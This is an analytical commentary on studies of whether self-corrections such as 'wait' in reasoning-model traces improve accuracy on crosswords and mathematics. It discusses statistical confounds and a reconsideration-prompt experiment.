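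On the crosswords, changes of mind seemed to help at low temperatures but not at 0.7, where traces with a change were 4.5 points less accurate. Going by the published rates, about 167 of the 509 traces with a change at the three lower temperatures were correct, compared with 37 of 506 at T = 0.7. But there were only 130 clues, and the model answered each eight times at each of 20 stages of training. At T = 0, the eight answers should be identical, so those 509 traces contain many near-copies. After accounting for the clue, the overall benefit was about 3 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.26). This is weak evidence that temperature affects whether a change of mind helps.

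The mathematics results do not show that changing course was a mistake either. A model is more likely to change course when its reasoning has already gone wrong. Suppose that 80% of traces go smoothly and are right 40% of the time. In the other 20%, the model gets stuck, and it would be right 5% of the time if it carried on and 15% if it changed course. Traces with a change would then look much worse than the rest, even though changing course tripled the model's chance of being right.

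*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) has the same problem. In 6,023 answers from a small model trained on R1's traces, the wrong answers contained twice as many words like "wait" as the right ones, but such words may just be a sign that the question is hard. Boppana and colleagues found fewer than half as many changes of direction per step in R1's MMLU traces when their probe was confident throughout. However, Scalena and colleagues found that words like "wait" appear about as often after a trace's commitment point as before it, so a single "wait" does not show that the answer is still open.

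A better test would cut each trace just before the reasoning changes direction, force an answer and compare it with the final one. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instead prompted a change by giving the smallest model its questions again with the instruction "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Averaged over all temperatures and stages of training, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. On the crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

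Random variation between attempts cannot explain the gain in mathematics, since it would be about as likely to spoil answers as to correct them. But the experiment did not include a second attempt with a neutral instruction, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reconsidering and how much from another round of reasoning. A similar request lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy in Pawitan and Holmes's experiment, but that model had answered without a reasoning trace, so it had little written reasoning to reconsider.
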